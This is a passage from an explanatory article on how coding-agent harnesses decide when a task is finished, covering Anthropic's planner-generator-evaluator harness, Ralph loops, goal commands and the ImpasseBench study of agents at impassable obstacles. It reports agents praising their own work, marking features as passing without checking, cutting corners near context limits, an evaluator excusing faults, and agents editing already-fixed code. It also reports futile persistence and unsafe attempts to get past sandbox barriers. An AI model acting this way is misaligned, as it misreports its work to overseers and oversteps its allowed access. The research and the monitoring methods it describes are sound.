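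The deployment can't settle the question either. It covers one team that chose to use the tool, with no comparison team and no data on bugs or how long later changes took. A merge means one reviewer found the change acceptable. The time to close includes waiting, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. The backlog lists some of the linter repairs as fully automatic, which means ruff could make the same edits without a language model. In those cases Pomona's contribution was mostly choosing the rule, dividing the work and submitting it.

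Williams and colleagues concede part of this. They call for replacing counts of merges and refusals with measures of reviewing effort, and for ways to tell important changes from merely valid ones. An easy first step would be to ask reviewers, a month after each merge, whether they would have missed the change if it had not been made.

### Standing instructions in GitHub Agentic Workflows

Bloomberg's agent could choose among many kinds of repair, whereas with GitHub Agentic Workflows, people usually decide in advance what kind of work each agent does. A developer writes a standing instruction in plain language, and GitHub's automation service starts an agent to follow it, either on a schedule or after an event such as a new issue. *Automating cross-repo documentation with GitHub Agentic Workflows* (GitHub, 2026) describes how the ten-person Aspire team uses this feature. An agent drafts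 documentation from the team's merged product changes, and a subject-matter expert reviews the draft.

Each workflow file begins with settings that determine when the agent runs, what it may access and which tools it has. The text below them describes the job. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, collected 1,248 of these files from 276 repositories with at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of interest). They sampled 294 files and could classify the instructions in 288.

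Of those 288 files, 76.7 per cent state a scope boundary, and 29.9 per cent require a change to the repository, such as a commit or a pull request. More require a new issue or discussion (41.7 per cent) or a comment on an existing one (39.6 per cent). A file can require more than one of these. Most of these standing instructions therefore don't require a diff that a maintainer has to review, although somebody may still have to read the agent's report.

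Khelifi and colleagues' figure for scope boundaries includes any limit on files, repositories, actions, targets or changes, not just limits on how much an agent may rewrite. In their example from the software company Elastic, the agent may edit files and propose a pull request but may not push changes directly. This restricts how its work reaches the project, but not how much it may rewrite. The figure may be too low, because they classified only the text and ignored limits in the settings. They didn't test whether any of these limits improved the agents' work.

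Bloomberg's team found with its ten-line target that a limit in an agent's settings has an advantage over one in its written instructions. Microsoft's ASP.NET Core project sets one limit in both places. Its instructions tell a triage agent to post at most one comment, and its settings block a second. Written instructions are better for conditions that require interpretation, including when to do nothing. Training on tests gives a model no practice at deciding this, and an instruction in the KubeStellar project lists three situations in which the agent must leave an issue alone.

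Developers can also revise an agent's limits when it oversteps them. In the repository for Microsoft's .NET runtime, one agent looks every 12 hours for failures in the automatic checks, another tries to repair them, and a third reads the maintainers' reactions and suggests better instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test for one platform, the third agent proposed sending such cases to the experts responsible for that code. People reviewed the new rule before it took effect.

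### Repo Assist and GitHub's merge figures

Repo Assist does a much wider range of work than most of these workflows. Don Syme, a researcher at GitHub, presents it in *Repo Assist* (2026) as help for maintainers returning to neglected projects. It labels issues, answers questions, proposes fixes and makes engineering improvements. The maintainer keeps control by reviewing its pull requests.

Repo Assist selects two tasks per run, according to slides GitHub (2026) published in April. In *Explore*, rsnodgrass, a developer considering it for his own project, says it selects about three, drawn at random with different weights from categories such as triage, tests, dependency updates and new features. If the draw works this way, no category has to wait until another is empty, as the "worth doing" category does in Pomona. But the agent could still pick only easy tasks within each category.

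Across 13 open-source repositories, maintainers and Repo Assist together closed 578 issues. Syme reports in *The Impact of Automated Repository Maintenance Assistance* that the median project closed issues eight times as fast as before and merged pull requests ten times as fast. Many of these projects were largely dormant, so a tenfold increase may still be a modest number of merges, and neither figure measures how much the changes helped users. Syme considers how fast maintainers decide to act the most important factor in the results, which agrees with Bloomberg's experience that review determines how fast the work goes.

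GitHub Next, the research group behind Agentic Workflows, has also built over 100 workflows for the repository where it develops the feature. *GitHub Agentic Workflows*, a series of posts by Syme, Peli de Halleux and colleagues, gives merge figures for many of them. Some workflows open pull requests themselves, while others file an issue or start a discussion, which another agent later turns into a pull request.

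| Workflow | What it looks for | Pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Daily Documentation Updater | Documentation that is out of date | 57 of 59 |
| Documentation Unbloat | Wordy documentation | 88 of 103 |
| Semantic Function Refactor | Functions in the wrong file | 112 of 142 |
| Large File Simplifier | The largest source file | 26 of 33 |
| Repository Quality Improver | A different area of quality each day | 25 of 40 |
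| Documentation Noob Tester | Steps that would confuse a newcomer | 9 of 21 |

The narrow documentation jobs had the highest merge rates, and the two open-ended jobs had the lowest. The team says some of the newcomer tester's ideas were too ambitious to implement immediately, so a lower merge rate doesn't necessarily mean the agent's suggestions were less valuable.

Large File Simplifier is the most interesting comparison with Pomona because it starts with the worst case instead of the easiest. It finds the largest source file and, if the file is too long, opens a single issue proposing how to divide it, unless an earlier issue of this kind is still open. The team merged 79 per cent of the resulting pull requests, close to Bloomberg's 82 per cent. An agent may therefore not need to rank tasks by ease to get its changes accepted, at least when it submits a plan before the code. But dividing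 a file is still fairly mechanical work, and the people merging the changes were developing the product that produced them. They also admit that with so many workflows, "No one can read all these outputs (except, of course, another workflow)".

### Progress agents in a mathematics project

A maintenance agent has no list of everything a project needs, so it can't easily tell useful work from a distraction. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that had such a list. The researchers used about 30,000 runs of Claude Opus 4.5 to translate a textbook of more than 500 pages into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Before proving began, a language model picked out the important theorems and definitions in each chapter. The final list had 340 targets, and the researchers measured progress against them so that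 activity alone wouldn't count.

Some agents did nothing but compare the state of the code with the targets, to keep the others from drifting into side issues. These progress agents ran 331 times and used only about 1 per cent of the project's tokens.

It was only partly effective. The book mentions some results without proving them, and the agents were told to leave those alone. But when an agent wrote one of them in Lean without marking it as cited, the harness treated the missing proof as ordinary work and assigned agents to it. In one case, they began developing an entire theory to prove a formula about domino tilings, which took effort away from the targets.

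Agents also worked around a harder problem, in which two chapters contained different, faulty definitions of the same operation. They proved the theorems that happened to be provable from a faulty definition and left comments and counterexamples for those it made false, but none investigated the cause across the whole project. Gloeckle and colleagues suspect that the prompts overemphasized immediate progress and that the reviewing agents were too protective of existing code.

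The researchers blame the progress agents' limited success on vague instructions. When the agents were told to check the repository for problems, they didn't look deeply enough to find the serious ones. The researchers interrupted the run a few times and started separate agents to report on every unfinished target, what was blocking it and which other proofs depended on it. They sometimes pressed these agents to investigate further. The reports became tasks for the next stage, and a larger share of the work succeeded after one such intervention. By the end of the week, the agents had proved all 340 targets.

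## Anthropic's long-running harnesses: who decides that an application is finished

The mathematics project could take its 340 targets from a printed textbook, but a request for a new application may be a single sentence. Three hours into the work, the agent cannot tell from that sentence how much is still missing. Anthropic has described two harnesses that address this problem. In the first, from November 2025, an agent writes down everything the finished application must do before any other agent starts coding. In the second, from March 2026, the agent that builds the application no longer decides whether it is finished.

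### A list of more than 200 unfinished features

A large application doesn't fit into one context window, so the harness divides the work into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the one before. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares this to engineers who work in shifts and arrive knowing nothing about the previous shift. When the team ran Claude in a loop with a prompt such as "build a clone of claude.ai" (Anthropic's chat site), even Opus 4.5 failed to build a production-quality application.

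The agents failed in two ways. Some tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. The next session found undocumented, half-written code, had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic program to run again. The second failure came later in a project, when a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done. That session had just started and still had plenty of context, but it had no record of the features that nobody had begun.

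Anthropic solved this with a first session, called the initializer, that prepares the project. It expands the prompt into a file of features, more than 200 for the chat site. It also writes a setup script, starts a progress log and makes the first commit. Each entry in the feature file describes something a user should be able to do and the steps for checking it. For the "New Chat" button, the steps are to open the main page, click the button and check that a new conversation begins, shows the welcome screen and appears in the sidebar. Each entry ends with a `passes` field, which the initializer sets to "false".

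All later sessions follow a fixed routine, which two members of Anthropic's Applied AI team, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, break down into six steps:

1. Find the working directory and read the progress log.
2. Start the application and run a quick test to confirm that it still works.
3. Choose one feature whose mark is "false".
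4. Write the code and try the feature in a browser, as a user would.
5. If it works, commit the code and change the mark to "true".
6. If any "false" marks remain, hand over to a new session.

Under this routine, the agent judges one feature at a time in each session, never the whole application. If 140 entries are still marked "false", the project is unfinished, even if it looks complete.

The method has two weaknesses. First, the feature list is a model's guess at what the user wanted, so a feature that the initializer leaves out never counts as missing. Wilson also said that the initializer could list hundreds of features and so commit later sessions to its design mistakes. Second, the agent that writes a feature also marks whether it works. The team stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text, but a session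 can still mark a button as working without clicking it.

### Context anxiety

*Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), by a member of Anthropic's Labs team, describes two problems that persisted after this work. The first is that some models start to wrap up when they think they are near the limit of their context window. Developers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the term implies nothing about what a model feels.

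When Cognition adapted its coding agent Devin to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its engineers found that the model was aware of its own context window, which they had not seen in a model before. Near the limit, the model summarised its progress and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task. According to Fortune (2025), Cognition also saw it cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that little space was left, even if it had plenty.

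Compaction gives the model more room, but Rajasekaran found that it did not stop Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up too early, a tendency that can persist because the same session continues. He instead used context resets, in which the harness ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty window and a written handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent has only the handoff and the project files to work from, so a poor handoff can lose information that a continuing session would have kept. Resets also add tokens, delay and complexity.

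Accounts differ on which models had the problem. Rajasekaran names Sonnet 4.5 and says the problem was largely gone in Opus 4.5, so he could drop the resets and rely on compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also names Sonnet 4.5. In the talk, however, Prabaker attributed the behaviour to Opus 4.5 and said it had disappeared with Opus 4.6. He may have misspoken, but Lin also found that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early when he used it for Cursor's browser. Rajasekaran doesn't count early endings for either model, so we can't tell how much less often Opus 4.5 stopped early.

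### Agents that praise their own work

The second problem is that agents grade their own work too generously. Rajasekaran found that they confidently praised output that a person would call mediocre. The bias was strongest in visual design, which has no pass-or-fail test, but poor judgement also hurt their performance on tasks with checkable results.

His remedy was to give the grading to a separate evaluator agent. The evaluator is also a language model and tends to grade other language models' output generously, but he found it far easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the builder criticise its own work. Anthropic's team also tried showing the evaluator the builder's transcript, but Prabaker preferred a structured handoff, because an evaluator that reads the builder's reasoning can also adopt its mistaken confidence.

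Rajasekaran first tried this on web pages. His four criteria were design quality, originality, craft and functionality. He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others. He calibrated the evaluator with scored examples that reflected his own taste. The evaluator opened each page in a browser, took screenshots, scored the page and wrote a critique. The builder then revised its work. Each run took five to 15 rounds and up to four hours.

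Scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. The written criteria helped even before the evaluator gave any feedback, since the first drafts were already noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The phrase "museum quality" in the criteria also had the side effect of making the designs look more alike.

The evaluator's scores were not a reliable guide to when to stop, either. The designs tended to grow more complex with each round, and Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A harness that always delivers its final version would have given him a page he liked less in those cases. But stopping early can also miss a more original design. In one run, the builder spent nine rounds on a polished but unsurprising page for a Dutch art museum, then discarded it and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors enter through doorways. He had not seen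 that kind of creative leap from a single attempt.

### Agreeing on "done" before coding

For complete applications, Rajasekaran added a planner and adapted the other two roles:

- The planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification. He told it to be ambitious about scope but to leave out technical details, because an early technical mistake would spread through everything built on it.
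- The generator writes the code in stages called sprints, taking one feature at a time.
- The evaluator uses the running application as a person would and also tests the server and the database. It grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality, and a sprint fails if any one grade falls below its threshold.

Before each sprint, the generator and the evaluator agree on a contract. The generator proposes what it will build and how to verify that it works. The evaluator can object that the proposal covers too much, that its tests are weak or that it ignores unusual cases. They exchange files until they agree, and then the generator starts writing code. If the sprint fails, the generator gets a detailed account of what went wrong.

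The November harness needed its whole list of checks at the start. In this harness, the agents agree on the checks for each part shortly before they build it, when they know more about the rest of the program. The evaluator also has more influence than Cursor's judge agent, which judged the work only at the end of a round. But nobody asks the user to approve the specification or the contracts, so the agents' idea of "done" can still differ from the user's.

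### The game maker

Rajasekaran tested the harness with a one-sentence request for a program for making retro two-dimensional games. The program had to include a level editor, a sprite editor (sprites are small pictures used in a game), behaviours for entities (characters or objects that the game controls) and a mode for trying out the game. He gave the prompt to a single agent and to the full harness, both running on Opus 4.5.

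| | Single agent | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the prompt | 16 features in ten sprints |
| Editors | Usable at first sight, in a cramped layout | More tools, better use of the screen |
| Playing the game | Entities appeared, but no key had any effect | The character moved and the game could run |
| Faults he found | The code did not connect the entities to the running game | The character sank into a platform, and a wall was too high to jump |

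The single agent's version looked plausible until he tried to play the game. Nothing on the screen showed where the fault was, so he had to read the code to find it. He could play the game in the harness's version, though it was unpolished in places and still didn't make clear that a user should create sprites and entities before filling a level.

The contract for the third sprint, which covered the level editor, had 27 criteria. These were specific enough that the generator could fix the faults the evaluator reported without investigating further. Prabaker mentions a logic error that affected the delete key and a mistake in the order of the server's routes, the rules that match each web request to a piece of code. The routing mistake had passed the unit tests.

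The harness cost about 22 times as much as the single agent, and Rajasekaran did not try giving the single agent a similar budget. A second session with instructions to play the game and fix whatever failed might have found the broken controls for a few dollars. He ran only a few demonstrations, chose the prompts himself and judged the results of a harness he had built, at the company that sells the model. The harness also added a planner, a design guide, contracts and an evaluator together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Still, the two versions clearly differed in whether the character responded to the arrow keys, a result that depends little on his judgment.

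The larger budget also paid for a larger product. The prompt named four features, and the planner's specification added animation, sound effects, music, sharing links and AI tools for drawing sprites and designing levels. Rajasekaran had told the planner to look for places to add AI. The extras may delight someone who wants an impressive demonstration, but a user who needed only the four features would have paid for work outside the request, as with the 600-line repair to `spend`.

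### An evaluator that excused the faults it found

A separate evaluator did not solve the grading problem at first. In early runs, it found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed faults that appeared only in unusual cases.

Rajasekaran corrected this by reading the evaluator's logs and changing its instructions where its judgement differed from his. After several rounds he found its grading reasonable, but the evaluator still missed small layout problems, awkward controls and bugs in deeply nested features.

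The evaluator therefore applied one developer's standard, as far as he could put it into words. A team with other priorities would have to repeat some of this work. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) notes that people remain important for initial calibration and quality checks. Prabaker hopes that much of the tuning will carry over between projects, because it corrects a model's recurring weaknesses.

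### What Opus 4.6 made unnecessary

Rajasekaran then tried to make the harness cheaper. He regards every component as an assumption about something the model can't do on its own, and such assumptions go out of date. At first he removed many parts at once, but the harness no longer matched the quality of the original and he couldn't tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing them one at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work, which gave him another reason to simplify.

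He dropped the sprints and moved the evaluator's check to the end of the build. He kept the planner because, without it, the generator started coding straight from the prompt and produced an application with fewer features. He wanted the fuller version for a new product described in one line, but an agent given a narrow bug report may do better without a planner told to be ambitious.

The evaluator's value now depended on the task. Opus 4.6 could handle some jobs reliably on its own, and for those the evaluator was a waste of money. On harder jobs, the evaluator still found important gaps. In Anthropic's published example, the new harness built a browser-based music studio in about four hours for $124. The evaluator praised the design in its first report, but over two rounds it found faults that a screenshot would not have shown. In the first round, users couldn't move clips along the timeline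 and the instruments had no controls. In the second, the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

A developer can learn whether a task is easy enough to skip the evaluator only by running the agent without it and checking some of the results. The evaluator may also be unable to judge what matters most to the user. For example, Claude could operate the music studio but could not hear the music it produced. The people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

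These results may not carry over to existing software. Wilson thinks the full pattern suits mainly new projects, unless a team adds extensive tests and customises it for its own code. An evaluator for an existing application needs to know its conventions. Prabaker did not name any production tool at Anthropic that this harness had built from start to finish, but he said the company reuses parts of the approach, such as separate agents for making and checking a repair. He also said the evaluator's scores are not very comparable between products.

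### Loops that keep an agent working

A much simpler way to handle an agent that stops too early is to restart it. In July 2025, Geoffrey Huntley published a well-known version called "Ralph Wiggum", one line of shell code that repeatedly gives a coding agent the same prompt file. Each pass begins with an empty context window, but earlier work is preserved in the files and commit history. The useful version includes a plan, and each pass takes one task from it, much as a session in Anthropic's November harness takes one feature.

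The one-line loop has no stopping condition, so a person has to stop it. *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026) recounts Huntley's warning about "overbaking", in which an agent left running too long starts adding bizarre features, such as quantum-resistant encryption.

Dex also got a poor result when he had one loop write specifications for a productivity tool and another build it. He had not read the specifications before the build, and when he did, they were far from what he wanted. In another test, a loop spent six hours bringing a messy codebase into line with a set of coding standards. Colleagues mostly liked the changes, but the pull request soon conflicted with other work and nobody merged it. He now runs such loops once a night and merges small changes, much as Bloomberg does with Pomona.

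In December 2025 Anthropic released a plugin based on the idea. It uses a stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop* explains that the hook resends the prompt until the agent prints an agreed phrase, such as "DONE", or reaches a maximum number of passes. Dex objects that the plugin keeps everything in one session and so misses the main point of Ralph, which is to give each small task a fresh context.

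The agreed phrase is also a weak test of completion. The training site Panaversity points out that the hook looks for an exact match. An agent that prints "DONE" too early therefore ends the loop, and one that finishes but words its message differently keeps going. Panaversity advises users to rely on the maximum number of passes for safety. A similar plugin, wiggum.sh, runs forever if the user sets neither a phrase nor a maximum.

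Goal commands replace the phrase with a condition. Anthropic added its `/goal` command to Claude Code in May 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's version for Codex. The two companies give the final decision to different models.

| Method | Who or what ends the work as complete | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Original Ralph loop | A person | Whatever that person inspects |
| Anthropic's Ralph plugin | The stop hook | A phrase printed by the agent |
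| Codex goal | The working model | Its own audit of the evidence |
| Claude Code goal | A second model | The conversation so far |

The Codex harness prompts the working model to audit its results before marking a goal as complete. According to *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (2026), the model must turn the goal into concrete deliverables and match each requirement to evidence. It may not treat passing tests as sufficient if the goal requires more than the tests cover. This is stricter than asking whether the work is done, but the model still grades its own work, a problem Rajasekaran found hard to correct with instructions. Claude Code uses a separate judge, but that judge can't run the program. In the game maker, a second agent found the faults by using the finished product, and neither goal command provides such an agent by itself.

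A vague goal gives either command little to judge by. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* rejects "Improve performance" and recommends a target such as cutting a checkout page's response time below 120 milliseconds on a named benchmark while all correctness tests still pass. An agent that cuts the time from 180 to 135 milliseconds has to continue.

An agent with a precise target can still run for too long. Suppose the checkout page depends on an outside payment service that alone takes 130 milliseconds. The agent could keep rewriting code and repeating the benchmark without ever reaching the 120-millisecond target. To prevent idle loops, Codex doesn't continue automatically after a turn without a tool call, and Claude Code ends the loop after several such turns. Neither rule stops an agent that runs the benchmark on every turn, because each run is a tool call.

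Users can set their own limits in Claude Code by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" to the condition. OpenAI advises users to say in the goal when the agent should give up and what it should then report, including the approaches it tried and what it needs to continue. When a Codex goal runs out of budget, the agent should summarise its progress and any obstacles, and the harness does not count the goal as complete.

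## When an agent should stop because it cannot finish: the ImpasseBench experiment

An agent cannot speed up an outside payment service by rewriting the checkout page. Someone who controls the service or the speed target has to step in, so the best the agent can do is report the obstacle early. Chen and colleagues built ImpasseBench, a set of test tasks, to measure whether agents do this. They took bugs that agents can often repair, added a fault to the working environment, and recorded what each agent did after its own commands revealed the fault.

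### Twelve conditions and four right endings

ImpasseBench has 102 repair tasks from ten Python repositories. The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, isolated from other systems, and has at most 80 steps. A step is one reply from the model, normally with one tool call. The researchers created twelve conditions and sorted them into four groups by what the agent can still achieve.

| Group | Conditions | Right ending |
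|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | The disk is read-only or full, the source code is locked against reading or against editing, a required package is unavailable, or the sandbox fails for good early in the run | Try reasonable remedies, then stop and report what outside help the task needs |
| Verification limits | The test files are unreadable, the Python installation is damaged, or the sandbox fails after the agent has edited the code | Save the useful edits and report that they are unverified |
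| Temporary faults | A Git command fails once, or the sandbox rejects two calls and then recovers | Retry and finish the repair |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check the behaviour, report the mismatch and leave the code unchanged |

An agent that gives up at the first error fails the temporary faults, and one that never gives up fails the persistent barriers.

Eight models attempted the tasks under every applicable condition and also without any fault, once with basic tools and once with an extra tool for requesting help. This produced 19,371 usable runs. Even with only the basic tools, an agent could finish and mark its work as unverified. The limit rarely interfered with normal work, since 98.5 per cent of runs with a temporary fault or no fault ended before reaching it.

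### The step at which the evidence suffices

For each condition, Chen and colleagues wrote a card listing the observations needed to recognise it. A program compared the output of the agent's commands with the card, and t* is the first step at which a run has produced all the required observations. A fixed deadline would be unfair because one agent may discover a locked file at its second step and another at its twentieth.

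Some cards require very little evidence. An error message that names a read-only disk is enough. For a missing package, the agent must see the import fail, then try and fail to install or download the package. For a lost sandbox, it must see three connection errors in a row, because the temporary version of this fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

Suppose the source code of `spend` belongs to the system's administrator. The agent's edit fails at step 3, and at step 5 a file listing shows who owns the code. The evidence now suffices, so t* = 5. The share of the remaining effort that the agent then spends is

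S = N_post / (B − t*)

where B is the limit of 80 steps and N_post is the number of valid tool calls after t*. If the agent makes 60 more calls, S = 60 / (80 − 5) = 60/75 = 0.80. It has used 80 per cent of its remaining budget on a file that only someone else can unlock.

In one recorded run, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash faced locked source code in the sqlparse library. The evidence appears at step 5 in the paper's opening figure but at step 13 in its table of recorded cases. The table lists 67 more calls after that, which gives S = 67/67 = 1. In a second run with the help tool, the same model had the evidence at step 12 and made 30 more calls before asking for help, so S = 30/68, or 0.44.

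Continuing in this way after t* under a persistent barrier is over-persistence. The opposite error is premature handoff, where the agent stops before it has enough evidence or before it retries a fault that would clear. S can't detect premature handoff because an agent that quits at the first error may never reach t*.

The cards make the scoring consistent, but they only detect that certain messages appeared in the run. This doesn't prove that the model understood them or that no remedy was left. S also counts every later call, including useful ones, so exact repeats are a clearer sign of stalled work. When the sandbox failed early, 79.3 per cent of the later calls by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 repeated an earlier call, compared with 5.9 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

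The artificial faults also make it clearer than usual when an agent should stop. In ImpasseBench, a third connection error shows that the fault isn't temporary, but only because the temporary fault always clears after two. A real outage may last five calls or five hours, and a colleague may unlock a file while the agent is still working. Because the researchers deliberately added every fault, the results can't show how often agents meet such obstacles in ordinary work.

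### Eight models at a persistent barrier

With the basic tools, 98.6 per cent of the runs at persistent barriers produced sufficient evidence, on average within eight steps, but 33.5 per cent of the runs continued until the budget ran out. The mean of S was 54.4 per cent, so on average agents spent more than half of the budget they had left when they obtained the evidence. Results differed widely between models.

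| Model | Bugs repaired without a fault | Mean calls after t* | Runs stopped by a limit | The same, with the help tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6% | 11.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 70.6% | 10.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% | 56.2 | 40.5% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 59.5 | 48.8% | 12.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.8% | 66.0 | 90.4% | 25.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56.9% | 67.9 | 87.1% | 13.8% |
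| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51.0% | 21.9 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43.1% | 14.6 | 0.6% | 0% |

Four of the eight models account for nearly all the exhausted budgets. Skill at repairing bugs doesn't explain the difference. The weakest model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, almost always stopped by itself, while Haiku 4.5 repaired more bugs and exhausted its budget nine times out of ten. Lin saw similar differences between models at Cursor. How long an agent persists seems to depend on the particular model.

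Some agents also tried to get past the barrier in ways Chen and colleagues class as unsafe. With the basic tools, 3.8 per cent of runs contained at least one unsafe request, counting those the system refused. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest rate, 18.0 per cent, and no other model exceeded 4.3 per cent. The researchers detected no unsafe request before the evidence was sufficient.

### When there was no bug to fix

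Agents did worst when someone had already fixed the bug, as in the last of the five outcomes for `spend`. These runs ended correctly 10.7 per cent of the time. The best model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, reached 30.4 per cent, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no correct runs. Agents seldom failed for lack of information. In 66 to 96 per cent of the runs, depending on the model, the agent successfully checked the reported behaviour before changing any source code.

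Needless edits often leave the program working. In a later trial with Qwen3-Coder 30B, only 13 of 102 runs ended correctly, but the code still passed the official tests in 86 runs. It failed in the other 16, where the agent had probably damaged code that needed no repair.

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) examined this situation more closely in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They gave agents running on five models 200 real bug reports for bugs that had already been correctly fixed. Edits to tests, comments or documentation didn't count as errors, a more lenient rule than ImpasseBench's. The agents still changed working code in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

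The instructions made a large difference to how often the agents left the code alone. Given only the bug report, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 65.0 per cent of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 60.5 per cent. An instruction to reproduce the bug before fixing it didn't help, with rates of 65.5 and 47.5 per cent. When the instruction also said to make no changes if the bug was absent, the rates rose to 80.5 and 88.5 per cent.

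Recorded runs of Sonnet 4.6 suggest why. The model recognised that the bug was already fixed in roughly 80 per cent of runs under each of the two longer instructions, but it edited the code less often when the instruction allowed it to do nothing. This fits the explanation that models are trained on tests, where an empty patch never earns a reward, though Gloaguen and colleagues didn't vary the training either.

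The better instruction, which gave agents the option to do nothing, also made them too passive. In another 150 tasks, the researchers applied an incorrect or incomplete fix, so the code still needed work. Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7 per cent of cases when given only the bug report and in 81.3 per cent when given the option to do nothing. For GPT-5.4 mini, the rate rose from 77.3 to 93.6 per cent. An agent that leaves correct code unchanged may therefore not have recognised that it is correct. A team that uses such an instruction still needs to test the reported behaviour.

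### A tool for asking for help

In half of the ImpasseBench runs, agents could call a tool named `escalate_to_human`. The call ended the run and filed a ticket describing the obstacle, the evidence, the attempted remedies and the help required. The prompt told agents to use the tool for lasting infrastructure problems they couldn't solve themselves. The experiment tests the tool and this instruction together, so it can't separate their effects.

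Chen and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task with and without the tool at persistent barriers, using only pairs in which both runs had sufficient evidence. The tool reduced the share of runs that exhausted the budget from 34.0 to 6.7 per cent. (The earlier figure of 33.5 per cent includes runs outside these pairs.) The mean number of calls after t* fell from 38.9 to 17.5, while agents took just as long to collect the evidence. The share of runs that made an unsafe request after t* fell from 3.89 to 0.68 per cent, perhaps partly because shorter runs leave less time to make one.

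The benefit depended on the obstacle. The next table shows the share of runs across all eight models that met the benchmark's rule for the right ending.

| Condition | Basic tools | With the help tool |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only disk | 52.8% | 86.0% |
| Full disk | 58.0% | 95.8% |
| Source locked against reading | 54.7% | 98.7% |
| Source locked against editing | 17.9% | 72.9% |
| Missing package | 43.9% | 39.8% |
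| Sandbox lost early | 74.5% | 94.0% |
| Unreadable tests | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| Damaged Python installation | 37.3% | 37.1% |
| Sandbox lost after an edit | 78.8% | 97.9% |
| Git fails once | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Sandbox fails twice | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| Bug already absent | 10.7% | 11.5% |

The tool made little difference when the agent had to judge its own work instead of reporting a blocked operation. It didn't help when a package was missing either. The eight models together filed only two tickets in 264 runs of that case.

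The missing package also exposes a weakness in the scoring. In 33 comparisons, the run without the tool ended correctly and the run with it did not. In 27 of these, the agent with the tool lost credit because it marked its repair as verified, not because it ran out of steps. The researchers examined nine such cases from GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent had run checks with the package isolated or replaced, and eight of its nine reports disclosed the limitation. Those checks may have been too weak, but honestly reporting a partial check is a different failure from making 60 pointless calls.

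Making it easier to stop also caused a few premature handoffs. When the sandbox rejected two calls and then recovered, agents asked for help instead of trying again in ten of the 816 runs with the tool. Nine of these runs used Terra and one used Kimi. All ten ended with an empty patch, although another call would have worked. In 14 similar runs, the same two models kept going and produced a patch every time, and eight of the patches passed the tests. Premature handoffs were rare, but on a service with frequent brief failures, each one would interrupt a person unnecessarily.

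### A monitor for a model that ignored the tool

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7 per cent of its runs with persistent barriers. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness that uses fixed rules to detect related failures in the tool output. If the output shows that an edit failed, that the administrator owns the file and that an attempt to change its permissions failed, the monitor puts these three facts into a reminder. The reminder also prompts the agent to consider what work is still possible and includes a partly completed ticket, but the agent is free to continue.

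The researchers tested the monitor on 102 new tasks with five persistent barriers. When the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps. Requests for help rose from 16.3 to 42.5 per cent of runs, and repairs completed after the barrier was removed rose from 7.6 to 21.8 per cent.

Most of the gain came from tasks where the agent couldn't edit the source code, in which completed repairs rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. Completed repairs fell from 32 to 26 when the sandbox failed. The monitor gave no reminders for that fault because repeated connection errors could mean either a lasting outage or a brief one. The script removed 83 barriers for 39 completed repairs without the monitor and 217 for 111 with it, so in a real project someone would have to step in about twice for each completed repair.

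The researchers also set a condition in advance for showing that the monitor did no harm on tasks without a fault, and the results didn't meet it. The repair rate fell from 50.3 to 49.0 per cent, and the sample was too small to rule out a larger drop. The monitor gave no reminders in those runs, so the difference is probably due to chance. They tested the monitor on only one model, which seldom asks for help. A model like Terra might respond to the reminders with more premature handoffs.

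### What the tickets left out

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 tickets from the persistent barriers and found that 74.1 per cent contained enough information for a reader to begin acting on them. Nearly all fully described the obstacle and the help required, but 35.7 per cent described the agent's own progress only partly, leaving it unclear what the agent had already changed, what remained to be done or whether it had tested anything.

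Models that filed more tickets did not necessarily write better ones. Kimi K2.5 asked for help in 82.0 per cent of its runs, but only 52.7 per cent of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B filed far fewer tickets, and 86.9 per cent of them were sufficient.

Terra gave its own model's tickets the highest marks. Its input didn't identify which model wrote each ticket, but it may still have favoured a familiar style, and the researchers haven't measured whether people would agree with its ratings. The input included only the task and the ticket, so Terra could rate a ticket as complete even if it contained false statements.

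### Obstacles that produce no error message

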